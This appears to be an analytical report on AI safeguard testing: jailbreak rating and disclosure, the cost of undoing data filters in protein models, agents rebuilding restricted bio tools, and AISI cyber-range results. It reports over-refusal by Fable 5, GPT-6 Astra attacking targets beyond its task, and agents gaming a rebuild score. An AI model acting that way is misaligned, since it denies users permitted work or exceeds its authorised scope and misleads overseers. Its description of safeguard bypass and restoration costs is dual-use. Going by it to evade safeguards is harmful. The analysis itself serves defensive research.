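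Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress warned that the order, which was based on a single report, could discourage AI companies from being open with the government about their models. Red-teaming depends on people looking hard for failures and reporting them. Both the finder and the developer have less reason to do so if any finding might take a product off the market.

### The replacement classifier

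With the government's help, Anthropic trained the new classifier to block the behaviour described in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier stops the technique in more than 99% of cases, and that in the remaining cases the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker would have a 50% chance of getting past the classifier within about 70 attempts, so the claim about vagueness matters as much as the percentage. Anthropic has not said how many attempts the 99% figure is based on.

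Like OpenAI's 0% after its own fixes, this figure covers an attack the developer already knew about. CAISI's testing provides broader evidence. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers agreed the safeguards, old and new, were "extraordinarily strong". Their verdict on the old safeguards is striking, because the same government department had treated those safeguards as a reason for emergency controls. But the verdict comes through Anthropic, without the hours spent testing, the success rates or a description of the attacks. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said only that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

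Anthropic acknowledged that the fix, a new classifier, flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, but gave no rate. Fable 5 was already strict. In launch week, Valentina Palmiotti, who heads offensive security research at IBM's X-Force, said it rejected anything even loosely related to cybersecurity, such as reading a blog post. Another security researcher, Matt Suiche, found that asking it to write secure code was enough to trigger the safeguards. The government's intervention therefore increased over-refusal in order to stop a behaviour that several unrestricted competitors would carry out on request.

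Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to later models and their safeguards when a release advances capabilities relevant to national security, with its own engineers working alongside the testers. It promised to notify officials of significant jailbreaks, share the fixes so that others can test them, and provide computing power for government research. It opened a HackerOne program for reports of cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5, set up round-the-clock monitoring of the main reporting channels, and began drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The industry's rating scale developed from that work.

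When the controls ended, Anthropic said that nobody had found a universal jailbreak of Fable 5. FAR.AI's leaderboard showed none in July either, but AISI's unfinished attack from June suggests that an expert who adapts their attack might still succeed.

Anthropic has since loosened some of the restrictions. It says it began with a very broad biology classifier because waiting for a precise one would have delayed Fable 5 by weeks or months, and that it later rewrote the rules to allow more harmless work. Anthropic also reports that the cybersecurity safeguards on Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, produce 60% fewer false positives. Part of that reduction comes from a policy change rather than better detection, because users may now ask the model to find vulnerabilities, though not to develop exploits. Most of what Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to do in June therefore doesn't require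 a jailbreak on Fable 5.1, but the exploit demonstration would still count as a bypass.

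## Rating and reporting a jailbreak: the Frontier Model Forum's scale

The US government treated the Fable 5 bypass as an emergency while Anthropic called it minor, and they had no shared scale for judging its severity. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, published such a scale, the Jailbreak Rating Framework. Version 1.0 covers only bypasses of cyber safeguards. Kumari reports in *Explained* (2026) that the Forum plans to test the framework on different jailbreaks and invited comments until 21 December. According to Tom's Hardware, the Forum advises against relying on the framework before then.

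The framework gives a jailbreak four scores from 0 to 3. The ends of each scale look like this:

| Score | 0 | 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | no better than existing models or tools | about as capable as the model without safeguards |
| Capability scope | one specific action or target, and no way to adapt it | at least two unrelated kinds of attack, without redesign |
| Ease of deployment | a highly skilled person has to steer the model | a novice can start an automated attack with little effort |
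| Ease of discovery | takes heavy spending on computing, privileged access or special infrastructure | anyone can look it up and use it |

A jailbreak's severity combines its capability gain and scope, and its likelihood combines its ease of deployment and discovery. The final rating is the sum of severity and likelihood and ranges from low to critical.

A draft scale that Anthropic published in July 2026, with four scores very similar to the Forum's, separates two kinds of skill that are easy to confuse. Hacking skill counts under capability gain, so a jailbreak scores lower if it produces many faulty exploits and only an expert can pick out the good ones. Skill at using language models counts under ease of deployment, which Anthropic calls "ease of weaponization".

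### Scoring two invented findings

Suppose a prompt gets a model to attack one outdated web server. A free tool can already do this, so the capability gain is 0, and the prompt works on nothing else, so the scope is also 0. The prompt scores 3 for discovery because it is on a public forum, and 3 for deployment because a novice can paste it in and wait.

The other finding is a reusable technique that restores nearly all the skill the model has without safeguards. The model is far ahead of any free tool, so the technique scores 3 for gain. It also scores 3 for scope because it works equally well for finding flaws and writing malware. An experienced user has to set it up, but the model then works alone, so 2 seems about right for deployment. Specialists with privileged access needed weeks to find the technique, so it scores 0 for discovery unless someone leaks it.

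| | One-target prompt | Reusable technique, private | Reusable technique, leaked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Capability scope | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| **Severity** | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Ease of deployment | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Ease of discovery | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| **Likelihood** | 6 | 2 | 5 |
| **Sum** | 6 | 8 | 11 |

These sums assume that each category simply adds its two scores. Tom's Hardware does not give the cut-offs between low and critical.

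If the scores were simply added, the harmless prompt would come within two points of a private jailbreak that would make the model carry out cyberattacks for its users. The Forum prevents such close ratings by making capability gain both a floor and a ceiling for the other scores. Because the prompt's gain is 0, its six points for likelihood can't raise its rating. The developer should still deal with it, but through its usage policies and the usual ratings for software flaws. The floor presumably keeps the reusable technique's rating high even while hardly anybody can find it.

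Adding severity to likelihood makes sense if the points are logarithmic, because expected harm is the product of the two and adding logarithms multiplies the underlying quantities. If each point stands for three times the risk, the three points added when the reusable technique leaks make it 3³ = 27 times as dangerous. The factor of three is invented, but Anthropic describes its levels as exponential, each several times more serious than the last. A logarithmic scale has no number for zero risk, so a jailbreak that adds nothing needs a separate rule. In Anthropic's draft, the scoring stops if the capability gain is zero.

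That draft also lets assessors raise the calculated level, but never lower it. They might raise it if a narrow and unreliable technique revealed a new critical flaw in widely used software, if the developer had no quick fix, or if the jailbreak combined dangerously with another one. Any scale built from these four scores needs such a rule, because a one-off bypass would otherwise score low for scope even if the one flaw it revealed could shut down thousands of companies.

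Tom's Hardware calls the two documents strikingly similar but could not confirm that Anthropic helped write the Forum's version.

### Which scores the Fable 5 bypass would get

The public facts about the Fable 5 bypass support rough estimates of two scores. The capability gain was 0 for the examples in Amazon's report, because weaker models could match them. But the score should describe the technique, and nobody has publicly tested whether the technique also unlocked the model's skill at hard exploits. If it did, the gain would be close to 3.

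The scope seems to be 1 or 2. A 0 looks too low, because the technique found several vulnerabilities and produced an exploit for one of them. A 3 would require two unrelated kinds of attack, but finding a flaw and exploiting it are steps in one kind of attack.

There is no good basis for the other two scores, because neither Amazon nor Anthropic has said how much a person had to steer the model or how much time and money the researchers spent before the technique worked.

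The missing scores wouldn't matter much if the gain were known. A gain of 0 gives the bypass the lowest rating however easy it was to use, and a gain of 3 gives it a high rating however hard it was to find. The scale would therefore have improved the argument in June by replacing a dispute over the word "minor" with one question about the size of the gain, which a few days of testing could answer. Without that testing, each side could still have picked the number it wanted.

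### The moving baseline

Anthropic illustrates the moving baseline with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw that month, when no other tool could, would have received a high rating. A jailbreak that did the same today would be rated zero, because every scanner already detects the flaw.

The Forum's scale resembles the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws. A CVSS base score runs from 0 to 10 and combines how easy a flaw is to exploit with how much damage that would do. Unlike a jailbreak rating, it stays the same when attackers get better tools. The Log4Shell flaw, for example, scored 10 in 2021 and still does. The comparison isn't exact, since CVSS rates the flaw and Anthropic's example rates a way of finding it. Still, readers can interpret an old CVSS base score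 without knowing its date, which is hard to do with a jailbreak rating.

A baseline that moves as other tools improve is right for deciding what to fix first. If a criminal can already rent a service that knocks websites offline, stopping a model from doing it protects almost nobody. But a moving baseline is a poor way to track danger over time. Suppose free tools complete 20% of a set of attack tasks and a jailbroken model completes 60%. A year later, the free tools complete 55%. The jailbreak's rating falls sharply because its gain has shrunk from 40 points to 5, even though people with the jailbreak succeed as often as before and people without it succeed nearly three times as often.

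The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) had already discussed this problem for risk assessments in general. It warns that moving baselines may allow "risk creep", a gradual rise in risk that no single assessment catches. But fixed baselines could hold back a careful company while competitors carry on with weaker safeguards. The report does not choose between the two.

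Competitors' failures can also lower the rating a company gives its own jailbreak. Suppose three companies have models that are equally good at hacking, each with a known jailbreak. If "existing models" includes models that an attacker first has to jailbreak, each company can cite the other two and give its own jailbreak a gain of 0. All three ratings would be correct, but none of the companies would have an urgent reason to fix its jailbreak. The Forum could avoid this by counting only help that people can get without a jailbreak. An open-weight model with almost no protection would still count, and probably should, since its developer can't withdraw copies that people have already downloaded.

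The top of the scale has a related problem. Raters assign a gain of 0 by comparing the jailbroken model with other tools, but a gain of 3 by comparing it with the same model without safeguards. A complete jailbreak of a weak model can meet both criteria. The ceiling rule suggests a 0 in that case, but if the model is only slightly better than free tools, it is unclear whether a complete jailbreak should score 1 or 3.

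One solution would be to publish both the share of the unguarded model's ability that the jailbreak recovers, which stays fixed, and the jailbreak's gain over other tools on a stated date. CVSS similarly keeps its base score separate from measures of current threats and of the user's own systems. The user's systems matter for jailbreaks too, because the same jailbreak is worse in an agent that can reach customer records than in a chatbot with no tools. Kumari cites Microsoft's view that severity depends on what an incident leads to, such as unauthorised access, and not on the technique alone.

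### Self-grading, and the missing domains

The developer whose safeguard failed will usually choose the tools for comparison, the step that leaves the most room for judgment. Before the Forum published its scale, Barton-Cooper and Gleave complained that companies grade jailbreaks by private and inconsistent standards, so a flaw one company puts in its top category may hardly interest another. They also pointed out that companies like to advertise how well their models withstand outside testers, which gives them a reason to understate a successful jailbreak.

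Common definitions address the inconsistency but not the incentive. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the finder to be able to appeal to an independent expert. If the company overrules the expert, a senior executive should have to approve the decision, and the override should appear in published statistics. The Forum could also give the same twenty findings to several companies and to outside raters during its trial period. The results would show whether developers consistently gave lower scores to jailbreaks of their own products.

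None of the four scores measures how many companies' models a jailbreak works on. *Jailbreak Evaluation* describes an earlier scoring system from 0din, a firm that runs bounties for AI flaws, which starts with this measure. Leaving it out seems like a flaw in a standard meant for the whole industry, because a jailbreak that works on four companies' models stays dangerous until all four have fixed it.

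The scale also leaves out biology and chemistry, and adding them would require changes to how its criteria are defined and measured. Measuring capability gain would require expert graders or an uplift trial, which could last longer than the developer has to fix the problem. Capability scope would need a new definition, since a jailbreak that helps with only one pathogen might be the most severe. Automation is a poor measure of ease of deployment when a person has to do the laboratory work.

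### Reporting a jailbreak like a software flaw

Before anyone can rate a jailbreak, its finder has to report it to somebody who can act on it. Software companies have a procedure for this called coordinated disclosure. The finder tells the company privately, waits, typically for a few months, while it prepares a fix, and can then publish.

In September 2025 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and AI Security Institute (AISI) proposed adapting this to AI. AISI's *From bugs to bypasses* describes the work as exploring how far cybersecurity methods can help. The two bodies started from the NCSC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Toolkit*, whose most basic recommendation is a dedicated email address or web form, so that reports reach people who can help fix the problem. According to Professional Security, they drew up principles for "safeguard bypass" disclosure and bounty programmes, based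 partly on AISI's experience of judging a public red-teaming contest. They warned that a company without sound internal processes might mishandle reports.

Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* adds that they saw the new bounties at OpenAI and Anthropic as a useful way to keep safeguards working after release. The following March, *Vulnerability disclosure for AI safeguards* (Parsons, 2026) discussed how open such programmes should be and how much they need to pay, both of which were still under discussion.

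The analogy with software has limits. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that a machine-learning model's behaviour comes from data rather than a programmer's logic, so the model's flaws are often hard to pin down but can be easy to exploit. A programmer can often correct a faulty line of code without affecting anything else, but retraining a classifier can lead to more refusals of harmless requests. Jailbreak reports are also harder to check, because a prompt that fails once may work on the next attempt.

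One reason Google has given for not running a disclosure programme for jailbreaks is that they are hard to fix and need long-term work across several disciplines. It relies instead on feedback buttons inside its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after training on a few examples. They tried the buttons and found that a user can flag a bad answer but can't describe the method that produced it. Their argument is stronger, because a developer has to know about a jailbreak before it can start fixing it, however long the fix takes.

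When a software company releases a patch, customers learn from a public notice that they need to install it. Users of a hosted AI model have nothing to install, so the case for publishing a jailbreak is instead that other companies may have the same weakness, and that governments and the public need to know how often safeguards fail. Current bounty rules make it difficult to warn other companies or inform the public. Anthropic's programme for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear jailbreaks forbids participants to disclose jailbreaks without its consent, even after they are fixed, and OpenAI's confidentiality agreement covers all findings. It is unclear whether a participant may warn a second company about a jailbreak that works on both companies' models.

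Some secrecy is reasonable, because a working prompt for weapons information is dangerous until every affected company has blocked it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would keep full prompts and harmful answers confidential. They would let researchers tell governments and other affected developers straight away, and describe their work in general terms once the jailbreak is fixed or a set waiting period has passed. Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 is already close to this. Anyone can submit without a confidentiality agreement, report the same jailbreak to other companies, and publish after agreeing the timing with Anthropic, although the programme doesn't pay.

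### When nobody answers

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, examined the policies of 264 companies and found that 36% offered no way to report a flaw. Only 18% explicitly mentioned risks specific to AI. A company that takes reports of stolen passwords may therefore have no one ready to deal with a jailbreak.

Publishing an address for reports does not ensure that a developer will respond to them either. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, at the address the company gives for problems with its models. His screenshots included redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. Mindgard, a security firm, says that Moonshot, the Chinese developer of Kimi, left Mindgard's report on the model unanswered for weeks in 2026.

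A company may not reply to a jailbreak report because its safety team is small or disorganised. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that it may also stay silent because acknowledging the report would create a record that victims of a later attack could use to show negligence. A duty to acknowledge reports within a fixed time would weaken the incentive to stay silent, because failing to reply would then count against the company as well.

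If the report in Moonshot's case concerned one of Kimi's open-weight versions, Moonshot also can't patch the copies that people have downloaded. The usual practice, where the finder keeps quiet until a fix is ready, then makes little sense. Publishing the details would help attackers for as long as those copies are in use, but saying nothing would leave the businesses that run them unaware of the weakness. The best compromise is probably a general warning that leaves out the prompt, and someone other than the developer needs to issue it.

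The CERT Coordination Center, founded at Carnegie Mellon University in 1988, takes reports of software flaws, arranges fixes among all the affected companies and then publishes advisories, so no single company can suppress a finding. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a similar clearing house for jailbreaks that would also grade them on a common scale, so that developers would not do the rating. In July 2026 researchers from MIT, Stanford and other universities released FLARE-AI, a free tool that sends reports of AI flaws to the CERT Coordination Center, though companies can still choose whether to respond.

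## Biological models that anyone can download: testing filtered data and restricted access

A developer's classifiers and account bans do not apply to someone who runs an open-weight model on their own machine. Refusal training comes with the weights, but it is easy to remove. Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, tested several open-weight language models and found that removing the safeguards was "pretty trivial and low-cost", according to RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026).

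Specialised biological models often have no refusals to remove. A protein language model, for example, learns from sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, much as a chatbot learns from text. It takes a sequence and returns predictions about it, but the input doesn't include the user's purpose. Developers usually release such models openly because they are useful for designing drugs and enzymes.

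The safeguard then has to be in the model itself or in the choice of who receives it. A developer can filter the training data so the model never learns a dangerous ability, or give the model only to vetted users. To test a filter, the red team tries to restore the missing ability and measures the resources needed. To test restricted access, it tries to build a substitute for the model. AISI published a study of each kind in October 2026.

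### What a filter takes away

Developers of biological models already commonly filter training data. The developers of Evo 2, a model of DNA, left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. In *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Siegel and Henderson describe this as a way to prevent misuse of a model that anyone can modify. But nobody outside the development team had an unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, so it was hard to tell how much capability the filter had removed or when an attacker had fully restored it.

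In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), mainly from AISI and Oxford, trained their own pairs of models. The models followed the design of ESM-2, a widely used protein model, in five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Some were trained on all the data, and others on data that excluded either human-infecting viruses or all viruses. The strictest filter also removed non-viral proteins that closely resemble viral ones.

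The team measured three abilities, each on viral and non-viral proteins: filling in hidden amino acids, predicting how mutations change a protein, and predicting which distant parts of a protein touch. They checked the mutation predictions by comparing the model's ranking with laboratory measurements. Maiwald and colleagues say no benchmark yet links such scores to biological risk, so the study shows whether a filter removes ability but not how much it reduces risk.

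AISI describes the filter as "effective and selective, but not necessarily durable". The evidence that it is effective is clearest in the larger models. At 650 million parameters, the strictest filter raised the error on viral proteins by 0.161 nats, so the model gave the correct amino acid about 15% less probability on average. At 3 billion parameters, removing all viral proteins from the training data lowered the correlation between predicted and measured mutation effects by 0.124, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Models with 150 million parameters or fewer showed no significant loss in predicting mutation effects.

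The filter also had little effect on non-viral proteins, for which the error changed by no more than 0.008 nats, or less than 1% in probability. From the smallest model size to the largest, the model trained without viral proteins improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered model at predicting viral mutations, but 99% as much at predicting non-viral ones. Contact prediction on non-viral proteins improved slightly at the two largest sizes.

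However, the average drop in performance depends heavily on one family, the retroviruses, which includes HIV. Retroviruses accounted for about 77% of the largest model's drop in filling in viral sequences, and they were the only family for which the team could be confident that filtering made mutation predictions worse. The unfiltered models were best at retroviruses, so filtering had more ability to remove there. ESM-2 is fairly weak on viruses, and filtering might remove more from a stronger model. Longer training would probably also widen the gap between the filtered and unfiltered models, which was still growing when the team stopped at less than a third of the original ESM-2's training steps.

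Removing only human-infecting viruses took out 0.11% of the data and raised the error by 0.102 nats. The strictest filter removed 42 times as much data but raised the error only 1.6 times as much. With the narrower filters, the error rose mostly on the viral families whose data the team had removed, so the models do not seem to have learned much about one family from the others.

### What it costs to put it back

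Maiwald and colleagues then trained the filtered models further on the missing proteins until they matched their unfiltered twins. These are the estimated costs of computing time at $4 an hour for an Nvidia H100 chip:

| Parameters | Filling in viral sequences | Predicting viral mutations |
|---|---|---|
| 150 million | $1 to $1.50 | no significant loss to restore |
| 650 million | $14 to $15 | $2 to $4 |
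| 3 billion | $47 to $79 | $16 to $23 |

The first column covers mostly viruses that infect bacteria. For the 650-million-parameter model, performance on proteins from more dangerous viruses cost less to restore, so even $79 may overstate the protection against misuse involving those viruses. The team tried only one kind of attack and says that cheaper ones may exist.

The restored ability seems to be as useful as the original. After the same extra training on laboratory data, the restored and unfiltered models scored within 0.001 of each other on held-out viral tests. Restoring the ability made the 650-million-parameter model slightly worse on non-viral proteins, by 0.011 to 0.026 nats, but that would hardly matter to an attacker.

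The cost of restoring a model rises with its size, and Maiwald and colleagues suggest it could become an obstacle for much larger models. A tenfold increase in size may not be enough. If the cost grew with the square of the model's size, which is faster than it grew between the two largest models, restoring a model ten times as large would cost $4,700 to $7,900, well within the nearly $30,000 that the novice in AISI's example safety case has. The trend is also uncertain, because each size had only one training run per filter.

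The estimate leaves out the skill an attacker needs, but that skill is getting easier to obtain. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* reports that a non-expert using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, undid Evo 2's filter in one weekend without any refusals. GovAI thinks the risk from the modified model is most likely low, because other public models already outperform it.

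### Why language models seemed to resist longer

A year earlier, filtering had looked much more durable. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter language models on text from which they had removed documents about dual-use biology. Their strong filter removed about 8% of the main training text by dropping every document that contained at least two terms from a keyword list. In a weaker version, a classifier reviewed some of the flagged documents so that harmless biology could stay in.

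The main test was WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about knowledge that is related to biological weapons but is not dangerous in itself. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the original questions right, so O'Brien and colleagues removed the questions that other models could answer correctly without reading the question text. They also made a version in which the model never sees the options side by side. The models trained on filtered data did no better than chance on that version. Their general abilities showed no decline.

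The filtered models resisted further training on biothreat-related text for up to 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens. Earlier defences, which developers add after the main training, typically fail within a few hundred steps. The claim that filtering is more than ten times as resistant is based on this comparison.

The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. By a standard rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so the attack on the language models used

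6 × 6.9 billion × 305 million ≈ 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations

Restoring the largest protein model took between 1.4 and 2.4 × 10¹⁹ floating-point operations. Its filter therefore took at least as much computation to undo as the language models' filter, although the tasks are too different for an exact comparison. Maiwald and colleagues estimated that reversing the language models' filter would cost under $100. They found this a small obstacle relative to an attacker's budget, whereas O'Brien and colleagues found filtering a large improvement over weaker safeguards. *Deep Ignorance* concedes that 10,000 steps is "not a very large amount" in absolute terms, because someone able to run a hundred steps can usually run thousands.

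The more important difference is the price of the data. Most viral protein sequences are public, already sorted by species and in the form the biological model needs. Text that would teach a language model to help with a weapon is harder to assemble. O'Brien and colleagues point out that WMDP's datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, even though they cover only harmless stand-ins for the dangerous material. They expect an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars on good training text, hundreds of times the cost of the computing. Nobody has measured how good the text would have to be, so it is only a plausible guess that the cost of data protects the language models.

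Language models trained on filtered data can still use dangerous information that someone gives them. When O'Brien and colleagues gave a filtered model a passage containing the answer, it did about as well as an unfiltered one. Adding a second defence that disrupts the model's internal processing of dangerous topics stopped this, but no defence they tested withstood further training combined with supplied documents. Someone who already has the right document may not need the model much, though the model could still explain it. Maiwald and colleagues suspect that protein models able to look up related sequences would have a similar weakness.

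The studies also found different effects from harmless retraining, which matters because ordinary users often retrain open models. Training the language models on Wikipedia text did not bring back any of the removed knowledge. In the protein study, extra training on non-viral laboratory data improved the filtered model's predictions about viral mutations, but it also improved the unfiltered model's predictions, and the filtered model stayed behind. Modeling viral proteins evidently depends partly on general skill, which a filter on viral data can't remove.

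It is unclear whether recovery will keep getting harder as models get larger. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, studied language models of up to 1.8 billion parameters and, like Maiwald and colleagues, found that filtering hurts larger models more. But as the protein models got bigger, they needed a growing share of their original training data to recover, and Maiwald and colleagues note that the language models did not follow this pattern.

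Filtering can still be worthwhile for a hosted model, because an attacker can't retrain the weights and a jailbreak would expose less harmful information. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports that removing CBRN information from the training data of Anthropic's experimental models cut their accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities by 33%, measured relative to random guessing.

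### Rebuilding a tool from its description

A developer may prefer not to release a model's weights if someone can undo its data filtering for less than $80. In *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, Carter and Butchello (2026) propose tiers of access, with vetting for the tools that cause most concern. They add that managed access lets somebody oversee how people use a tool. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind already vet users for advanced functions of their hosted models, according to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026).

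Withholding a tool is a safeguard only while the tool is hard to rebuild. *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026), by researchers from AISI and SecureBio, tested how hard it is for coding agents to rebuild three published tools. ProteinMPNN proposes an amino-acid sequence for a protein of a given shape. RFdiffusion3 designs new protein shapes and is the most complex of the three. The third, which the researchers do not name, designs small molecules, and its developer has never released the code.

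Each agent had 12 hours, one modest graphics chip, no internet and the training data. It received either the abstract of the scientific paper about the tool or the full paper. The team scored the agent's version on one function of the original, where 100% means that it did as well as the released tool. This table gives averages over three attempts:

| Agent | ProteinMPNN, abstract | ProteinMPNN, paper | RFdiffusion3, abstract | RFdiffusion3, paper |
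|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 101% | 110% | 20% | 23% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 82% | 91% | invalid | invalid |
| Kimi K3 | 87% | 92% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T | 68% | 77% | 2% | 18% |

By focusing on the one number the test measured, the agent could score above 100% without building a better tool. Still, ProteinMPNN's own published code reached only 89% within the same 12 hours. An attempt cost $19 on average.

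None of the attempts clearly rebuilt RFdiffusion3. GPT-5.6 Sol's versions scored around 100%, but they only looked up known protein structures and returned near-copies. Claude Opus 5's best attempts reached about 60%, but their designs almost entirely lacked one of the two basic structural elements of natural proteins. A user who checked only the score could have mistaken either result for a success, so an attacker would still need some expertise to tell whether the rebuilt model worked.

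These failures are weak evidence that RFdiffusion3 is beyond current agents. The original training code also scored 0% under the same limits, so 12 hours on one chip may be too little compute for anyone to succeed, and an agent with a larger budget might do better.

The unreleased molecule tool is the closest to the situation that access controls are meant for, and all four agents matched it, averaging between 99% and 102% of its performance. But the measure was also the easiest. It was the share of generated molecules that are chemically valid, which does not show whether they would do anything useful in the body.

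Memory may have helped the agent rebuild ProteinMPNN, which has been public since 2022. In 17 of 24 attempts at ProteinMPNN, a model that screened the records found signs that the agent recalled details it had not been given, compared with 3 of 24 attempts at the unreleased tool. A new tool that no agent has read about could therefore be harder to rebuild than ProteinMPNN.

### What restricted access can still protect

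For a simple tool, keeping the code private while publishing the method seems to offer little protection, and keeping the paper private as well may not add much. On ProteinMPNN, agents averaged 84.5% with only the abstract and 92.2% with the paper, and some of the small difference could be due to memory.

Coding agents may also create a barrier by refusing to do the work. The team also tried Claude Fable 5, which refused. The open-weight models Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-2.4T did not refuse, and Kimi K3's best version of ProteinMPNN reached 98% of the original's score.

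The remaining obstacles are computing power and data. The researchers gave the agents the right training data, which removed a large part of the work, and the three tools are small enough that the attempts needed little computing power. A tool that needs far more computing power, or data that its developer never published, should stay out of reach for longer. Both AISI studies therefore suggest controlling the data. The protein study gives some reason to think this could work, because models did poorly on a viral family without data from that family. Data controls can't do much about sequences that are already in public databases, but they could apply to new measurements of how dangerous viruses behave.

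A developer who relies on managed access should also repeat the rebuilding test whenever better agents appear. A tool that an agent can't rebuild this year may cost $30 to rebuild next year, and the vetting would then inconvenience legitimate scientists without stopping anyone else. The developer would also lose the oversight that Carter and Butchello hope for, since nobody can monitor a rebuilt copy.

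Other defences do not depend on where the model came from. Companies that make DNA to order can catch a dangerous design by screening orders, whether the design came from a vetted tool, a restored one or a rebuilt copy. RAND recommends combining this screening with managed access, early detection of misuse and a rapid response to an attack. Its researchers stress that getting information from a model is one small step, and that an attacker would still have to obtain materials and make and test the agent.

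## The UK AI Security Institute's public record of cyber testing

AISI can attack a model before its public release but can't block the release. Its influence depends on what it tells ministers, developers and the public. So far it has published far more about what models can do than about how well their safeguards resist attack.

Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, announced the institute in November 2023 at a summit at Bletchley Park. Earlier that year, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had told him that AI was advancing faster than they had expected. According to a New York Times report carried by The Indian Express in 2026, the institute had about 100 staff from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, and £360 million in government funding. Pay below the senior leaders is capped at £145,000, and many of the staff turned down far more from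 AI companies.

The institute gets early access to models under voluntary agreements with the main developers, but the companies don't tell it how they train them. It has no regulatory power and relies on others to act on its findings. AISI's *Our Research Agenda* describes three ways those findings are meant to have an effect: the institute briefs British and American officials, turns its results into international good practice, and tells developers about dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards.

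### The published results by date

AISI keeps a dated list of its posts, and the business magazine Raconteur summarises the two reports that the institute wrote with its American counterpart in 2024. These are the main entries on cyber:

| Date | Subject | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Several leading models, not named | first technical results, on both capabilities and safeguards |
| November 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded), with the US institute | well ahead of other models in biology and engineering; several jailbreaks found |
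| December 2024 | OpenAI's o1, with the US institute | cyber risk similar to that of the older GPT-4o |
| December 2025 | Trends Report | two years of results on capabilities and safeguards |
| Early 2026 | Seven models on two simulated networks | none finished the 32-step attack |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | first to finish the 32-step attack |
| Spring 2026 | GPT-5.5 | second model to finish a simulated attack from start to end |
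| July 2026 | Open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | level with closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3, with the US centre | behind the leading closed American models |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra in simulated tests | attacked targets outside the scope of its task |
| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | both solved the hardest network so far |

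The early results were of limited use to outsiders. The May update, AISI (2024), reported weaknesses in some leading models without identifying the companies that had to fix them. By 2026 the institute was naming models and publishing quickly. It was the only government body outside the United States with access to Mythos Preview, and it published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model.

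The lead of closed models over open-weight ones seems to be shrinking. It was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025 and is now 4 to 7 months. GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, so open models would match it between January and April 2027 if the current gap holds. This fits the institute's expectation, reported in Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test*, that comparable open-weight models may appear in 2027.

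### From The Last Ones to Zero Energy

Most of the institute's older cyber tests are single puzzles in which the model has to exploit a flaw to find a hidden string. A cyber range is a simulated network in which the model has to chain many such steps while keeping track of what it has learned.

The 32-step range, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a small, weakly defended company. The model starts with some access to the network. A skilled human would need about 20 hours to complete the attack. The designers planted a route to the goal, so they know every step on it and can see how far a model gets even if it doesn't finish.

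None of the seven models AISI tested on a cyber range early in 2026 completed it. Mythos Preview did so in April, and GPT-5.5 followed within weeks. In May, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete both ranges then in use, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

AISI had already started on harder networks. It spent five months building Zero Energy with the security company SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped review the design. The network belongs to a fictional research company and has separate sections for corporate, management and research systems. Its defences include single sign-on, encrypted or signed internal traffic and automatic protection on each machine. The model has no login and must recover a credential that gives administrative control of the research section, without hints about how to do it.

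Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 out of 11, with a twelfth cut short by an unrelated fault. Twelve successes in a row are compatible with a true success rate as low as 78%, so they show that the model is very reliable but not that it will always succeed. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are harder to interpret because the simulation has no planted route, and therefore no list of steps to show whether the model came close.

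| | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | 11 of 11 | 12 of 12 |
| Median time | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
| Median cost | $429 | $168 |

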